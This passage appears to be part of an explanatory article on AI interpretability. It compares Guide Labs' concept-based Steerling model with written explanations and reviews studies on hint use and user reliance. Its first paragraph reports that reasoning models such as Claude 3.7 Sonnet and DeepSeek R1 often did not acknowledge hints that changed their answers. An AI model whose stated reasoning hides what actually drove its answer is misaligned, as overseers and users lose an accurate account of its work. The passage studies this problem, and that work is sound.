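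Newer models that reason at length before answering had the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now well behind the best models, so these percentages may not hold for current chatbots.

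A concept layer wouldn't necessarily do better on these tests. "The answer is always (A)" isn't a topic, so Steerling might represent it in an unnamed concept or the remainder, or use it in an earlier layer where no concept shows it. The pattern would then be missing from the list of concepts, like the hospital tag in the X-ray study by Adebayo and colleagues. Steerling has a separate tool that marks which words in the prompt influenced an answer, and this might expose a hint. But the tool doesn't use the concepts, and similar tools exist for standard models, although Guide Labs argues that they are less reliable on those models.

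Like plausible concepts, explanations in words can mislead users. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions give users something to check, which a list of topics mostly doesn't. Steerling can retrieve similar passages from its training data, but Guide Labs cautions that similarity doesn't mean the passages caused the answer.

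Neither Guide Labs nor Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues compared concepts with written explanations. The closest comparison is the steering test, in which a written request worked about as well as raising a concept, but that test measured control, not understanding. A direct test would add a group that gets written explanations to the conditions Bogani and colleagues compared, using the same model for every group. Participants would then predict how the model would respond to a changed question and decide which of its answers to reject.
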